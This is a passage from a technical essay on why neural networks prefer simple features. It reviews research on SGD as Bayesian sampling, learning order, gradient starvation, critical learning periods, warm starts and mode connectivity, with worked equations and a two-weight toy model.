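for each function that fits, and zero for the others. This is Bayes' rule, with P(f) as the prior. In the running case, the colour rule and the shape rule both fit every training image, so training leaves the odds between them where they were. If the shape rule takes 30 more bits to describe, a is 1 and both rules lie close to the bound, colour is about a billion times as likely. Ten random starts would then all lead to colour, roughly as Scimeca and colleagues found. Nothing in the calculation refers to the order of learning, so if training really works this way, (a) is right.

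### Does gradient descent choose functions at the same rates?

Gradient descent starts from one random setting of the weights and follows the slope of the loss, whereas random sampling draws weights until some fit. In a first comparison on their seven-input network, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that two variants of SGD reached individual functions about as often as random sampling would. They used variants because plain SGD did not reach zero error on the task, and they called for much more work on the question.

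Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, did that work on a larger scale. In their main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits on 10,000 training images. They defined a function by its labels on 100 test images, so 2^100, or about 10^30, functions could fit the training data. They trained the network a million times from different random starts, stopping each run as soon as it classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared. For comparison, they estimated how often each function would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only those that fit the training data.

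SGD and random sampling usually produced a given function at frequencies within a factor of ten of each other, although an average function has a probability of only about 10^−30. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that turned up in both samples covered 97.7% of the SGD runs. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimizers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and with a recurrent network on film reviews. They conclude that SGD is not the main source of the bias, though it causes smaller differences.

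This is good evidence for (a) as an account of the typical outcome, but the comparison leaves out things that matter for path dependence. The 100 test images came from the same source as the training images. A network that uses colour and one that uses shape can label such images identically, and this method would count them as one function. Every run also started from ordinary random weights, so the experiment did not test prepared starts. Liu and colleagues' random-label preparation led to networks that fit the true labels but generalized badly, and random sampling almost never produces that kind of solution.

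Another gap is in how Mingard and colleagues estimated the random-sampling frequencies. Waiting for random weights to fit 10,000 labels would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a formula for the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights. The hidden layers of that idealized network do not adapt to the data, which means it does no feature learning. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, reports that training approximates Bayesian sampling in wide networks, but that the match can break down and that this leads to feature learning. The best evidence for the match therefore comes from the conditions in which networks do the least feature learning, whereas the dispute over path dependence is mostly about which features they learn.

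### Changing the prior

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, changed the prior to test whether it causes networks to prefer simple functions. A correlation between two sets of frequencies cannot establish causation. They used a ten-layer network with seven yes-or-no inputs and tanh activation functions, which squash each sum into the range from −1 to 1. In such a network, a wider spread of starting weights weakens the bias toward simple functions, so they compared a spread of 1 with a spread of 8. They trained each network until it fitted 64 of the 128 possible input combinations, then tested it on the other 64.

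When the target function was simple, the network with the weaker bias generalized much worse. The functions it learned were typically more complex than the target, while the other network's most common function was typically simpler. When the target was very complex, both did badly. A third learner, which picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance.

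Even the weaker prior made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Mingard and colleagues explain why such a large advantage was not enough. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−aK), then the total probability of all functions at that level is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

With a = 1, the two factors cancel, and the network is about equally likely to start at any level of complexity. With a = 0.8, the functions at one level of complexity are together about 1,000 times (2^10) as likely as those 50 bits simpler, although each one is far less likely. A modestly weaker bias can therefore make the network more likely to start with a complex function than a simple one.

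*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same work, describes how to account for the training data. A function with error rate ε fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, so one that is wrong on 10% of inputs would fit 64 examples about once in 850 tries. Multiplying this probability by the prior at each level of complexity closely predicted the complexity of the SGD-trained networks, for three different targets and several training set sizes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with a wider spread of starting weights also generalized worse. The preprint leaves open whether SGD adds useful biases of its own, and treats the effect of feature learning as a separate problem.

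The experiment favours (a), but it doesn't isolate the prior. The size of the starting weights also affects training, including how far apart in time the network learns its features (formula below). A proponent of (b) could argue that the larger starting weights weakened simplicity bias by disturbing the order of learning. Ruling this out would require finding solutions by a method that doesn't learn features in any order.

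### Finding solutions without gradients

Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues used such a method in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). Their simplest procedure, guess and check, draws complete sets of random weights until one classifies every training example correctly. Because the network doesn't learn step by step, it can't learn one feature before another. On small training sets, test accuracy was comparable to that of SGD. They got similar results with pattern search, which tries changes to the weights without computing a gradient and keeps those that help.

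Simple functions can therefore win without being learned first. This is the cleanest evidence for (a), although the training sets had to be tiny. If the network gave each labelling of 32 two-class examples equal probability, guess and check would need about four billion draws on average. The bias toward simple functions shortens the search, but the method is still infeasible for ordinary datasets. Chiang and colleagues also measured test accuracy rather than which of two equally good features the networks used. Their result shows that the order of learning isn't necessary for simplicity bias, but it could still have a large effect in training by gradient descent.

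*Neural Redshift* (2024) disputes the title of Chiang and colleagues' paper. It argues that the result depends on how the network's weights translate into functions, and little on the loss. The result held under a different loss function but disappeared under an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. Bad solutions with low training loss exist, but random draws from an ordinary network seldom find them. This objection strengthens the counting account because it places the bias in the architecture, before any training. It also fits with Teney and colleagues' finding that a different activation function can make a network favour the complex feature. Researchers are still studying the wider question of whether networks need gradient descent to generalize, theoretically in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) and with a very crude optimizer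 in *Deep lifts* (2026).

### Which features fill weight space?

All these comparisons deal with whole functions, whereas Scimeca and colleagues tried to measure how much of weight space corresponds to each feature. Since training on matched images nearly always gives a colour solution, they obtained solutions for the other features by training on all combinations of features, with the chosen feature as the correct label. They obtained colour solutions the same way to keep the comparison fair.

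They then used three measures. First, they plotted the loss around each solution in two random directions. The surface was flat and wide around colour solutions, and steeper and narrower around orientation solutions. Second, in the test already mentioned, they randomly shifted the weights and retrained on matched images. Colour survived the largest shifts, followed by shape, size and orientation. Third, they joined pairs of solutions by curved paths along which the network continued to fit the matched images. On each path the network switched from one feature to the other, usually abruptly. On the path from colour to orientation, it relied on colour until close to the orientation end.

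Their complexity estimates mostly follow the same ranking. The smallest network that could memorize the size labels had about 4,600 parameters, more than colour needed and fewer than shape needed. Even 273,000 parameters were not enough to memorize the orientation labels. But the estimates rank size as simpler than shape, whereas shape was more robust than size in the shift test. Scimeca and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in face photographs, where networks relied more on ethnicity than gender and more on gender than age. After large shifts, none of the three features clearly dominated within 50 epochs.

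Scimeca and colleagues base their counting argument on the bound on P(f), but their measurements support it only indirectly. A path is a line through a space with many thousands of dimensions, so colour's share of its length could be very different from colour's share of the volume. The shift test has a more serious problem because it involves retraining. A large shift destroys the network's fit, so the network has to learn again, and under (b) it would start with the feature it learns fastest. Colour would then survive larger shifts even if colour solutions were no more numerous than shape solutions, so the results fit (a) and (b) equally well.

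### Why does gradient descent learn some features first?

The basic calculation behind (b) comes from a network simple enough to solve exactly. In work from 2013, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli analysed linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies and adds. The data for such a network break down into modes, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. The strength s of a mode measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. Let a be the strength the network has learned so far (a different quantity from the constant in the bound on P(f)). In a two-layer network with small, balanced starting weights,

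τ × da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a time constant that gets shorter as the learning rate rises. The factor (s − a) is the remaining error. The factor a appears because the two layers multiply each other, so the gradient on each layer is proportional to the weight in the other. When both are small, both learn slowly. Each mode therefore follows an S-shaped curve, with a long flat start, a rapid rise and a levelling off. If a starts at a₀, the mode reaches half its final strength at

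t = (τ / 2s) × ln((s − a₀) / a₀)

If two modes with strengths 3 and 1 both start at a₀ = 0.001, the stronger reaches half its final value at 1.33τ and the weaker at 3.45τ. When the network has learned half of the stronger mode, it has learned only about 1.4% of the weaker one. Larger starting weights bring the two times closer together. If a₀ is 0.1, the times are 0.56τ and 1.10τ, so the gap shrinks from about 2.1τ to about 0.5τ. Changing the spread of the starting weights, as Mingard and colleagues did, could therefore also alter the learning order, although their networks weren't linear.

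Saxe and colleagues' result supports only the first half of (b). In their analysis, the network learns modes in a definite order, but each mode has its own error, which remains until the network learns that mode. A network that trains for long enough therefore learns them all. The order can affect the outcome only if the features compete to reduce the same error.

Nonlinear networks also tend to learn simple statistics of the data before complicated ones. Biderman and colleagues review work on this tendency, called distributional simplicity bias. In 2023, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt found that networks trained with SGD first use differences between the average inputs of each class, then the way pairs of input values vary together, and only later statistics that involve three or more values. In 2024, Nora Belrose and colleagues extended this to real data. They edited images from one class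 to match the low-order statistics of another, and networks early in training classified the edited images as members of the other class. They also tested networks on artificial data that shared only the low-order statistics of the real data. The loss first fell and then rose as the networks came to depend on statistics that the artificial data lacked.

In the running case, a network that learns in this order would learn colour first. The average red image differs from the average green image in its colour channels wherever the objects are. If the objects appear at random positions, the average square and the average ellipse are both blurs, and most of the information about shape lies in how pixels vary together. The slab features of Shah and colleagues also fit this order. When the slabs are symmetric around zero, the positive and negative examples have the same average, so a network that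 has learned only class averages cannot use the slab features.

Biderman and colleagues caution that the real bias may be toward patterns that occur disproportionately often in the training data, and that patterns with simple statistics may be frequent because of nature or the way people collect data. Networks would then learn simple features first because they are common. This could happen under Saxe and colleagues' formula, where s depends on a pattern's frequency as well as its size. A pattern that appears in a tenth of the examples gives a weaker mode than the same pattern in all of them. Biderman and colleagues also note that distributional simplicity bias is not a version of spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, or vice versa, and suggest that frequency might unify the two.

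Frequency cannot fully explain why simple features win, because Shah and colleagues' networks learned the linear feature even though every feature appeared in every training example. But frequency could explain much of what happens with natural data, where nobody controls how often each pattern appears. The simplicity and frequency explanations both support an account based on the order in which networks learn features. They differ on whether networks learn a feature first because it is simple.

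### How does the first feature hold back the second?

Gradient starvation provides the competition that Saxe and colleagues' model lacks. In classification with two classes, let f now stand for the network's score in favour of the correct label. The usual loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−f)), and the gradient on every weight contains the factor

1 / (1 + e^f)

This factor is 0.5 when f is 0 and about 0.0067 when f is 5. It depends only on the total score, not on which feature produced it. Once colour has raised f to 5, the gradient for learning shape is about 75 times smaller than at the start.

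Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues analysed this effect in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). In one example, a network learns to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line separates the crescents, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the crescents are slightly further apart, so that a straight line can just separate them, the network relies almost entirely on one coordinate, even though it has the same capacity and the other coordinate still carries information.

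"Gradient Starvation" also proves a version of the effect for networks in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move. Under some conditions, making one feature stronger reduces how much the trained network responds to another. The loss includes a penalty on large weights, and in the lazy regime such a loss has a single minimum, so training would end there whichever feature was learned first. People usually cite gradient starvation in support of (b), but this theorem describes an end point that doesn't depend on order. Order can matter only if the weights move far enough for the loss to have more than one minimum, or if training stops before it reaches the minimum.

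### A worked example with two features

The following model is an illustration and does not describe any real network. It has two weights, a and b, and a single training example, for which the score in favour of the correct label is

f = 3a² + b²

The term 3a² is the contribution of the simple feature and b² that of the hard feature. The squares imitate a two-layer network in which both layers have the same weight, and the factor of 3 makes the simple feature more effective for a weight of a given size. The loss is log(1 + e^(−f)). Under gradient flow, the weights change at the rates

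da/dt = 6a / (1 + e^f)  and  db/dt = 2b / (1 + e^f)

The shared denominator is the starvation factor. It slows both weights equally, so it cancels when we compare their growth. Whenever b grows by a factor of k, a grows by a factor of k³. The first two results below follow from this relation. The third adds a penalty on large weights, so the relation no longer holds.

In ordinary training, both weights start at 0.01. By the time f reaches 5, a has grown about 129-fold to 1.29, while b has grown about fivefold to 0.05. The simple feature then supplies over 99.9% of the score, although the hard feature alone could also have fit the example.

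Only very unusual starting weights could reverse this. With a at 0.01, b would have to start about 35 times larger for the two features to contribute equally at f = 5. If both weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, the hard feature is ahead at that point in about 3 of 100,000 runs. Runs with different seeds would agree almost perfectly, as they did in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments, and both (a) and (b) predict this.

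**Training on the hard feature first.** Now suppose we hold a at 0.01 and train b alone until b² = 4, then train both. When f reaches 5, b has grown by another 12% and a by 40%, but a started so small that it is still only 0.014. The hard feature therefore supplies over 99.9% of the score. The early phase reversed the outcome, as (b) predicts.

The simple feature still grows faster, so it eventually overtakes the other, as (a) predicts, at about f = 924. Getting from f = 4 to f = 5 takes about 5 units of time in this model, and getting to 924 takes about 10^397. A computer using standard 64-bit numbers would round the gradient to zero well before then. The two hypotheses therefore disagree less about this model than they seem to. In the limit of infinite training, the simple feature wins from either start, which is the kind of end point that Morwani and colleagues' theorem describes. In any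 practical training run, the feature that came first stays ahead, so a theorem about where training converges can be true and still fail to predict what a trained network does.

**Adding a penalty on large weights.** Add λ(a² + b²) to the loss, where λ is a small positive number. The penalty pulls each weight toward zero at a rate of 2λ times its size. Begin again from the hard feature. The weight b settles where the pull from the penalty balances the remaining gradient, which happens when 1/(1 + e^f) = λ. At that point, the simple feature's weight changes at the rate

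da/dt = 6λa − 2λa = 4λa

so a grows exponentially at rate 4λ. The penalty keeps some error in place indefinitely, and the simple feature makes better use of that error for each unit of weight. With λ = 0.01, b settles at about f = 4.6. The simple feature overtakes after roughly 130 units of time, and the hard one then dies away. In the final state, the sum of the squared weights is about 1.9 instead of 4.6, and the score is higher as well, at about 5.7.

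This third result is the one (a) predicts, although the early training was the same as in the second. Whether the early feature lasts depends on the training recipe, as the effect of initialization did in Das and colleagues' experiment. Mingard describes a related effect in a toy network whose functions correspond to logical expressions. The smallest weights that can compute a function correspond to the length of its shortest expression, so weight decay penalizes complexity. In real networks, the experiments on forgetting test how far a penalty can remove an early feature. In the model, a penalty can remove the hard feature only if the simple feature's weight, a, is above zero. If a is exactly zero, its gradient is also zero, and the hard feature stays however strong the penalty.

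Changing the 3 to a 1 makes the two features equally easy to learn. Both weights then grow by the same factor at every moment, so the ratio between them never changes, with or without the penalty. If a starts at 0.02 and b at 0.01, the first feature supplies 80% of the score throughout training. The split is set by chance at the start and lasts, as (c) predicts. The same equations can therefore produce the behavior that each of the three hypotheses predicts, depending on how much easier one feature is than the other, what the network learns first, and whether training includes a penalty on large weights.

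## Does poor data early in training do lasting harm?

The two-weight example in the last section showed how early training could have a lasting effect. Researchers have looked for such effects in real networks by training them on poor data first and good data afterwards. The idea comes from biology, where covering one of a kitten's eyes early in development can permanently impair vision in that eye. Biologists call the time when this can happen a critical period. In a neural network, a critical period is a part of early training when faulty data lowers final performance, even after long training on good data.

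### Blurred images at the start of training

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. For the first t₀ epochs, they shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which blurred out the fine detail. They then trained each network on the original images for 160 more epochs, whatever the value of t₀, so every network, including the control (t₀ = 0), saw the same number of clean images.

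If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher than the control's, and about three times as high in the worst cases. Achille and colleagues also blurred the images for a fixed 40 epochs and varied when the blur began, to find out when the network was most sensitive. The harm was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, when an undisturbed network's accuracy is rising quickly. A blur that began much later did little or no harm. These figures apply to one network and one training recipe. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) points out that this work and its early successors offered no systematic way to identify when a critical period occurs.

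The effect also appeared in a ResNet-18 and in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits. It was stronger in deeper networks. Switching to the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, made little difference. More weight decay made the critical period longer and less sharp.

Some kinds of faulty data did no lasting harm. Networks first trained on upside-down images recovered fully after training on upright ones. Networks also recovered from permuted labels, where, for example, every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog "ship". A network can correct a permutation by changing only its last layer. The random labels in Liu and colleagues' experiment had no consistent relation to the correct labels.

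In another control, Achille and colleagues replaced each image with white noise, so the network could only memorize which noise pattern went with which label. This did lasting harm, but less than blur, even though blurred images contain some information about the classes and noise contains none. Missing information therefore can't fully explain the harm. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network wrongly learns from blurred images that pictures have no fine structure. The first-layer filters fit this account. A network trained normally had many filters that responded to fine detail, while one trained on blurred images had only smooth filters, which stayed smooth if the blur ended after the critical period.

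### Does Fisher information explain the critical period?

Achille and colleagues looked for a quantity inside the network that would explain the timing. They used the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's predictions depend on small changes to its weights. If p_w(y|x) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to label y for image x, then

tr(F) = the average of ‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖²

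The average is over training images x and over labels y drawn from the network's own predictions. A high trace means that small changes to the weights change the predictions a lot. Achille and colleagues interpret the trace as the strength of the network's effective connections, and as the amount of information the weights hold about the training data.

In normal training, the trace rose steeply and then fell, while accuracy continued to improve slowly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same time. The middle layers normally had most of the information, but when the blur lasted until epoch 100, the higher layers had more of it, and the balance hardly changed after the images became sharp. If the blur ended earlier, the layers could partly reorganize. Achille and colleagues conclude that the network loses "information plasticity" (its ability to redistribute information between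 layers) once the trace has fallen. They picture training as passing through a narrow bottleneck in the loss surface and getting trapped in a flat valley. Other experiments, however, test more directly whether a run settles into one basin.

The link between the trace and the critical period is a correlation. Achille and colleagues matched the two curves using an exponential formula with three adjustable constants. Many quantities change quickly early in training and slowly later, so a good match is weak evidence that the trace causes the critical period. To show that it does, researchers would need to change the trace and see whether the critical period changes too.

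Later studies disagree on whether a high trace is good or bad. In Achille and colleagues' experiments, the networks harmed by blur had the higher trace. By contrast, *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) compared networks that received weight decay at different times and found that those whose trace peaked higher during training did better on test images, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was only 0.29 for the trace at the end of training. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2020) intervened on the trace directly by adding a penalty on it to the loss, which improved generalization. It also found that networks with a very high trace early in training generalized poorly. The effect of the penalty shows that the trace, or something that changes with it, affects generalization, but the study didn't test recovery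 from blur.

### How can a short deficit have a permanent effect?

Critical periods also occur in networks simple enough to analyse with equations. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, studied a network with two pathways, a and b. Each pathway is a chain of D linear layers, both receive the same input, and the network adds their outputs together. As in Saxe and colleagues' analysis, the data break down into modes, each with a strength s. In the simplest case, every layer of pathway a has the same weight q_a for a given mode, so the pathway contributes q_a^D to the output. The weight then grows according to

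τ × dq_a/dt = q_a^(D−1) × (s − q_a^D − q_b^D)

and the equation for pathway b is the same with a and b swapped. The two pathways share the remaining error, the term in brackets, so they compete as features do in gradient starvation.

Depth matters because of the factor q_a^(D−1). Suppose a temporary deficit stops pathway b from learning until each layer weight in a is 0.2 and each one in b is still 0.1. Both pathways then learn normally until together they reach s = 1. With two layers, both weights grow by the same factor, so a supplies 80% of the final output. With three layers, the larger weight grows by a larger factor, and a supplies 99.5%. With four layers, a supplies 99.98%. A small head start can therefore leave one pathway supplying almost all of a deep network's output, even though nothing in the equations reduces the network's ability to learn as training goes on.

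Kleinman and colleagues' simulations show the same behaviour. In a four-layer network trained at a constant learning rate, blocking pathway b for the first 150 epochs led pathway a to learn every mode. A block in the middle of training affected only the modes that the network had not yet learned, and a late block had almost no effect. In another simulation, they blocked b early and permanently removed one mode from a. Pathway b then learned only that mode. So b could still learn after the block, but it failed to learn the other modes because a had already accounted for them.

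However, the complete network computed the same function in every case, so the deficit changed which pathway the network used but not its predictions. To study the effect on predictions, Kleinman and colleagues gave deep linear networks a different task, filling in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table of numbers. The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to build it, so a low-rank table is simple. Deep linear networks with small starting weights tend to find low-rank solutions.

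The networks trained on a table of rank 10 and then on one of rank 5, with 2,000 of the 10,000 entries provided. The longer they trained on the first table, the worse they predicted the missing entries of the second, and the effect was larger in deeper networks. Starting with a table of rank 2, or with a different table of rank 5, did no harm. The harm also disappeared when 3,000 or 4,000 entries were provided.

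Early training on a more complex task can keep a network from finding the simple solution it would otherwise reach, but only when several solutions fit the data. The runs used a constant learning rate, so the effect doesn't require a falling one. It's unclear whether the result carries over to colour and shape, because the runs used linear networks, which cannot learn the kind of nonlinear feature that makes shape difficult.

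### When does regularization have to act?

Training without regularization early on can also do lasting harm. Golatkar and colleagues trained networks for 200 epochs and applied weight decay or data augmentation during only part of that time. Stopping either one after about 100 epochs did no measurable harm to test accuracy, but starting late reduced it. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had a test error of about 5% with weight decay from the beginning and about 7% when weight decay began at epoch 50.

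They also tried applying weight decay for just 50 epochs. Compared with no weight decay, this improved accuracy by 1.92 percentage points when it began at epoch 0, by 1.39 points at epoch 25 and by 0.24 points at epoch 50. Data augmentation had much the same effect regardless of when in training they applied it.

Golatkar and colleagues conclude that weight decay helps by steering the weights toward a good region early in training, rather than by changing which solutions have the lowest penalized loss at the end. When weight decay started or stopped late, the weights kept moving, so the networks were not simply stuck, but this movement did not improve accuracy.

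This seems to conflict with the two-weight example, in which a penalty gradually replaced the early feature with the simple one. But that penalty needed a long time to work, and late weight decay in these experiments had much less opportunity to act. The pull of weight decay at each step is proportional to the learning rate, which fell by 3% per epoch. By epoch 50, the pull on a weight of a given size was 22% of its initial strength. Golatkar and colleagues also got similar results with a learning rate that dropped tenfold every 60 epochs. Their test at a constant rate of 0.001 was inconclusive because the networks never reached good accuracy. These results show that late weight decay doesn't help under these schedules, but not what it would do at a high learning rate.

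### Starting from half the data

Early data can do harm even when it isn't faulty. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) divided a training set at random into two halves. They trained a network on one half until it converged, then trained it on the full set starting from the resulting weights, which is called a warm start. They trained another network on the full set from random weights. Both networks fitted the training data, but the warm-started one was usually less accurate on new images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with SGD reached 51.7% after a warm start and 56.2% from random weights. With Adam, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. (Accuracy was low partly because they used a small learning rate and no data augmentation.) Logistic regression, whose loss has no separate local minima, lost little or no accuracy from a warm start.

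Even a few epochs of training on half of the data lowered the final accuracy. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, reproduced this effect with four optimizers, each at a constant learning rate. It remained when they introduced the rest of the data gradually, and it grew when they divided the data into more stages. They point out that "loss of plasticity" can mean that a network becomes unable to fit new data, fits them more slowly, or fits them perfectly but generalizes worse. Warm starts cause the third problem, so a low training error doesn't mean that a network has escaped the influence of its early data.

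Ash and Adams suggest an explanation based on simplicity bias, in which the first round of training may rule out the simple solutions that would most naturally explain the full dataset. This resembles what happened with the rank-10 table, although they did not measure the complexity of their networks' solutions.

They also found a remedy called shrink and perturb, which multiplies every weight by a constant between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before each new round of training. In an experiment where 1,000 new images arrived in each round, a constant of 0.6 gave the same accuracy as retraining from scratch, in much less time. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident but changes few of its predicted labels, and provably none in a ReLU network without bias terms or normalization layers. So a network can apparently keep much of what it learned early and still generalize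 as well as one trained from scratch.

### What happens when the learning rate goes back up?

Achille and colleagues gave every network 160 clean epochs, but not at the same learning rate. The rate fell by 3% per epoch from the start of training, including the blurred epochs. A network trained on blurred images until epoch 60 therefore began its clean training at 16% of the initial rate, and one trained on them until epoch 100 began at 5%. The control began its clean training at the full rate. Some of the harm might come from the low learning rate during recovery.

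*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Under the original learning rate schedule, blur again did lasting harm, as did a warm start on only 1,000 images. When Pawlak reset the learning rate to its initial value of 0.1 as the clean or full data arrived, the harm disappeared for warm starts and nearly disappeared for blur. Resetting to lower rates helped less. Resetting to 0.001 made things worse when the blur ended at epoch 20 or 40, because the original schedule's rate was still higher at those epochs.

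Achille and colleagues had rejected the learning rate as an explanation because they also found a critical period when the rate was constant. That constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the initial rate in their main experiment, where the rate takes about 128 epochs to fall that far. The control shows that critical periods don't require a falling learning rate, but not that they would occur at a high one, so it is compatible with Pawlak's result.

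A constant learning rate can also become less effective as training goes on. In a network whose output doesn't depend on the overall size of its weights, as is roughly true of networks with normalization layers, what matters for gradient descent is the effective learning rate, or

effective rate = η / ‖w‖²

where η is the nominal learning rate and ‖w‖ is the size of the weights. If the weights double in size, the effective rate falls to a quarter. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, treat critical periods and warm starts as examples of primacy bias, which is lasting harm to the learning of later data caused by what a network trained on first. They raised the effective rate again during training. This made the networks change their internal features faster and improved generalization after warm starts. The increase had to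 be temporary, because networks also need small steps to make fine adjustments at the end.

Other results are consistent with this. Berariu and colleagues found that a tenfold higher learning rate in the second phase greatly reduced the warm-start gap. They suspect that early training makes the gradients less noisy, so the network explores less and settles in a narrower minimum. Ash and Adams tried twelve combinations of learning rate and batch size in each phase, and some of the warm-started networks did as well as those trained from scratch. But these networks took about as long to train as new ones, and their final weights bore little resemblance to the weights they had started from, so they seem to have recovered by forgetting what they learned in the first phase.

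A high learning rate may thus remove the harm by erasing much of what the network learned early. If so, Pawlak's result is consistent with early learning having a strong influence as long as later steps are small. Achille and colleagues wrote that no amount of additional training could overcome the deficit, but this now looks true only of training at low learning rates. The small gap that remained for blur after Pawlak's reset could be a more lasting effect, or a better schedule might remove it. An experiment that kept the effective learning rate high from before the blur ended until well after would help settle this.

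### Is lower accuracy the same as a lasting choice of feature?

The blur and warm-start experiments show path dependence, because networks with different training histories reached different accuracies even though their final training data was the same. But a drop in accuracy doesn't show which features a network uses. The network might use the same features as the control, but less precisely, or it might have memorized more of its training images. Achille and colleagues' smooth filters suggest that the network continued to rely on coarse features after fine detail became available. A direct test would use images that combine the coarse outline of one class with the fine detail of another, just as the red triangle separates colour from shape in the running case.

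Among the blur experiments, Pawlak's class-specific deficits come closest to showing a lasting preference. Pawlak corrupted the images of only some classes during the first phase of training, so during that phase the corruption was a clue to the class and a possible shortcut. When five of the ten classes had been corrupted, the networks still often confused those classes with the other five, in both directions, after training on clean images. They did not confuse the always-clean classes with one another in this way. Pawlak reports that resetting the learning rate helped less with this kind of deficit and that overall accuracy can stay high, which makes the problem easy to miss.

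These confusions show that early data can leave a specific pattern of errors, but they don't identify the features that cause it. The corruption was gone in the second phase, so the network also wasn't selecting between two features that both still worked.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, measured something closer to feature choice. They cut each CIFAR-10 image into a left and a right half and sent the halves through separate early layers of a ResNet-18, which then combined them. At first they blurred only the right half. Then they trained the network for 180 epochs with both halves sharp. For each unit in the last hidden layer, they calculated

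(V_left − V_right) / (V_left + V_right)

where V_left is how much the unit's activity varies when only the left half of the image changes, and V_right is the same for the right half. The result is 1 for a unit that responds only to the left half, −1 for one that responds only to the right, and 0 for one that responds equally to both. (Which side counts as positive is arbitrary.)

After normal training, most units responded about equally to both halves. If the blur had lasted long enough, the units responded only to the left half, even though the right half had been sharp for 180 epochs and contained useful information. Accuracy fell much less, because the left half was enough to classify most images. Accuracy can therefore seriously understate how much early training has changed what a network relies on. The results were similar at a constant learning rate of 0.0005, but that rate is also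 low, and the experiment did not include a reset to a high one.

The effect also depends on the task and the training objective. In a related experiment, Kleinman and colleagues trained networks to recognize actions from pairs of video frames, but temporarily took the two frames from different videos. This prevented the networks from learning about motion, which mattered for the task, and final accuracy fell by up to 20%. Networks that first learned to reconstruct missing parts of the frames, using information from both, were much less sensitive to the same disruption.

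The split-image experiment shows that a preference formed early can persist when an equally good source of information becomes available. But it can't distinguish hypotheses (a) and (b), because neither half of the image is simpler. The original blur experiment is limited in a different way, because it teaches the network coarse features first, which networks tend to learn first anyway, so the early data and simplicity bias favor the same features. The reversed-order test avoids this problem by teaching the harder feature first.

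## When does a training run settle into one basin, and do basins differ in the features used?

Other researchers have tested whether different runs end in the same flat valley, which Achille and colleagues did not check. They looked for basins, which are low-loss regions of weight space where the loss does not rise along a straight line between any two networks. If a run settles into one basin early, and each basin goes with particular features, then early training determines which features the network uses. There is much better evidence that runs settle into a basin early than that each basin goes with particular features.

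### The loss barrier and the branching experiment

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two trained networks with the same architecture, each written as one long list of numbers. Mixing the lists in proportions α and 1 − α gives the weights of a third network. As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along a straight line from θ₂ to θ₁. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss on this line, above the interpolated loss of its ends:

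B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂) ]

If two networks each have a loss of 0.1 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is at least 1.4. Two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier is close to zero, and researchers usually take this to mean that they share a basin. The test is informative only along a straight line, because curved paths of low loss join most pairs of trained networks, even those that rely on different features, as Scimeca and colleagues found for colour and orientation.

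In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used the barrier to find when a run settles. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and random augmentations. They measured the barrier between the finished copies in classification error instead of loss, and called the network stable at step k if the barrier was below 2 percentage points. The copies have the same history up to step k, so any barrier must come from the random differences after it.

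With k = 0, only the smallest network was stable. For all the others, the error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, although the copies had started from identical weights. But every network became stable well before the end of training, judged by its error on test images:

| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
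| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later than this, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step they tried.

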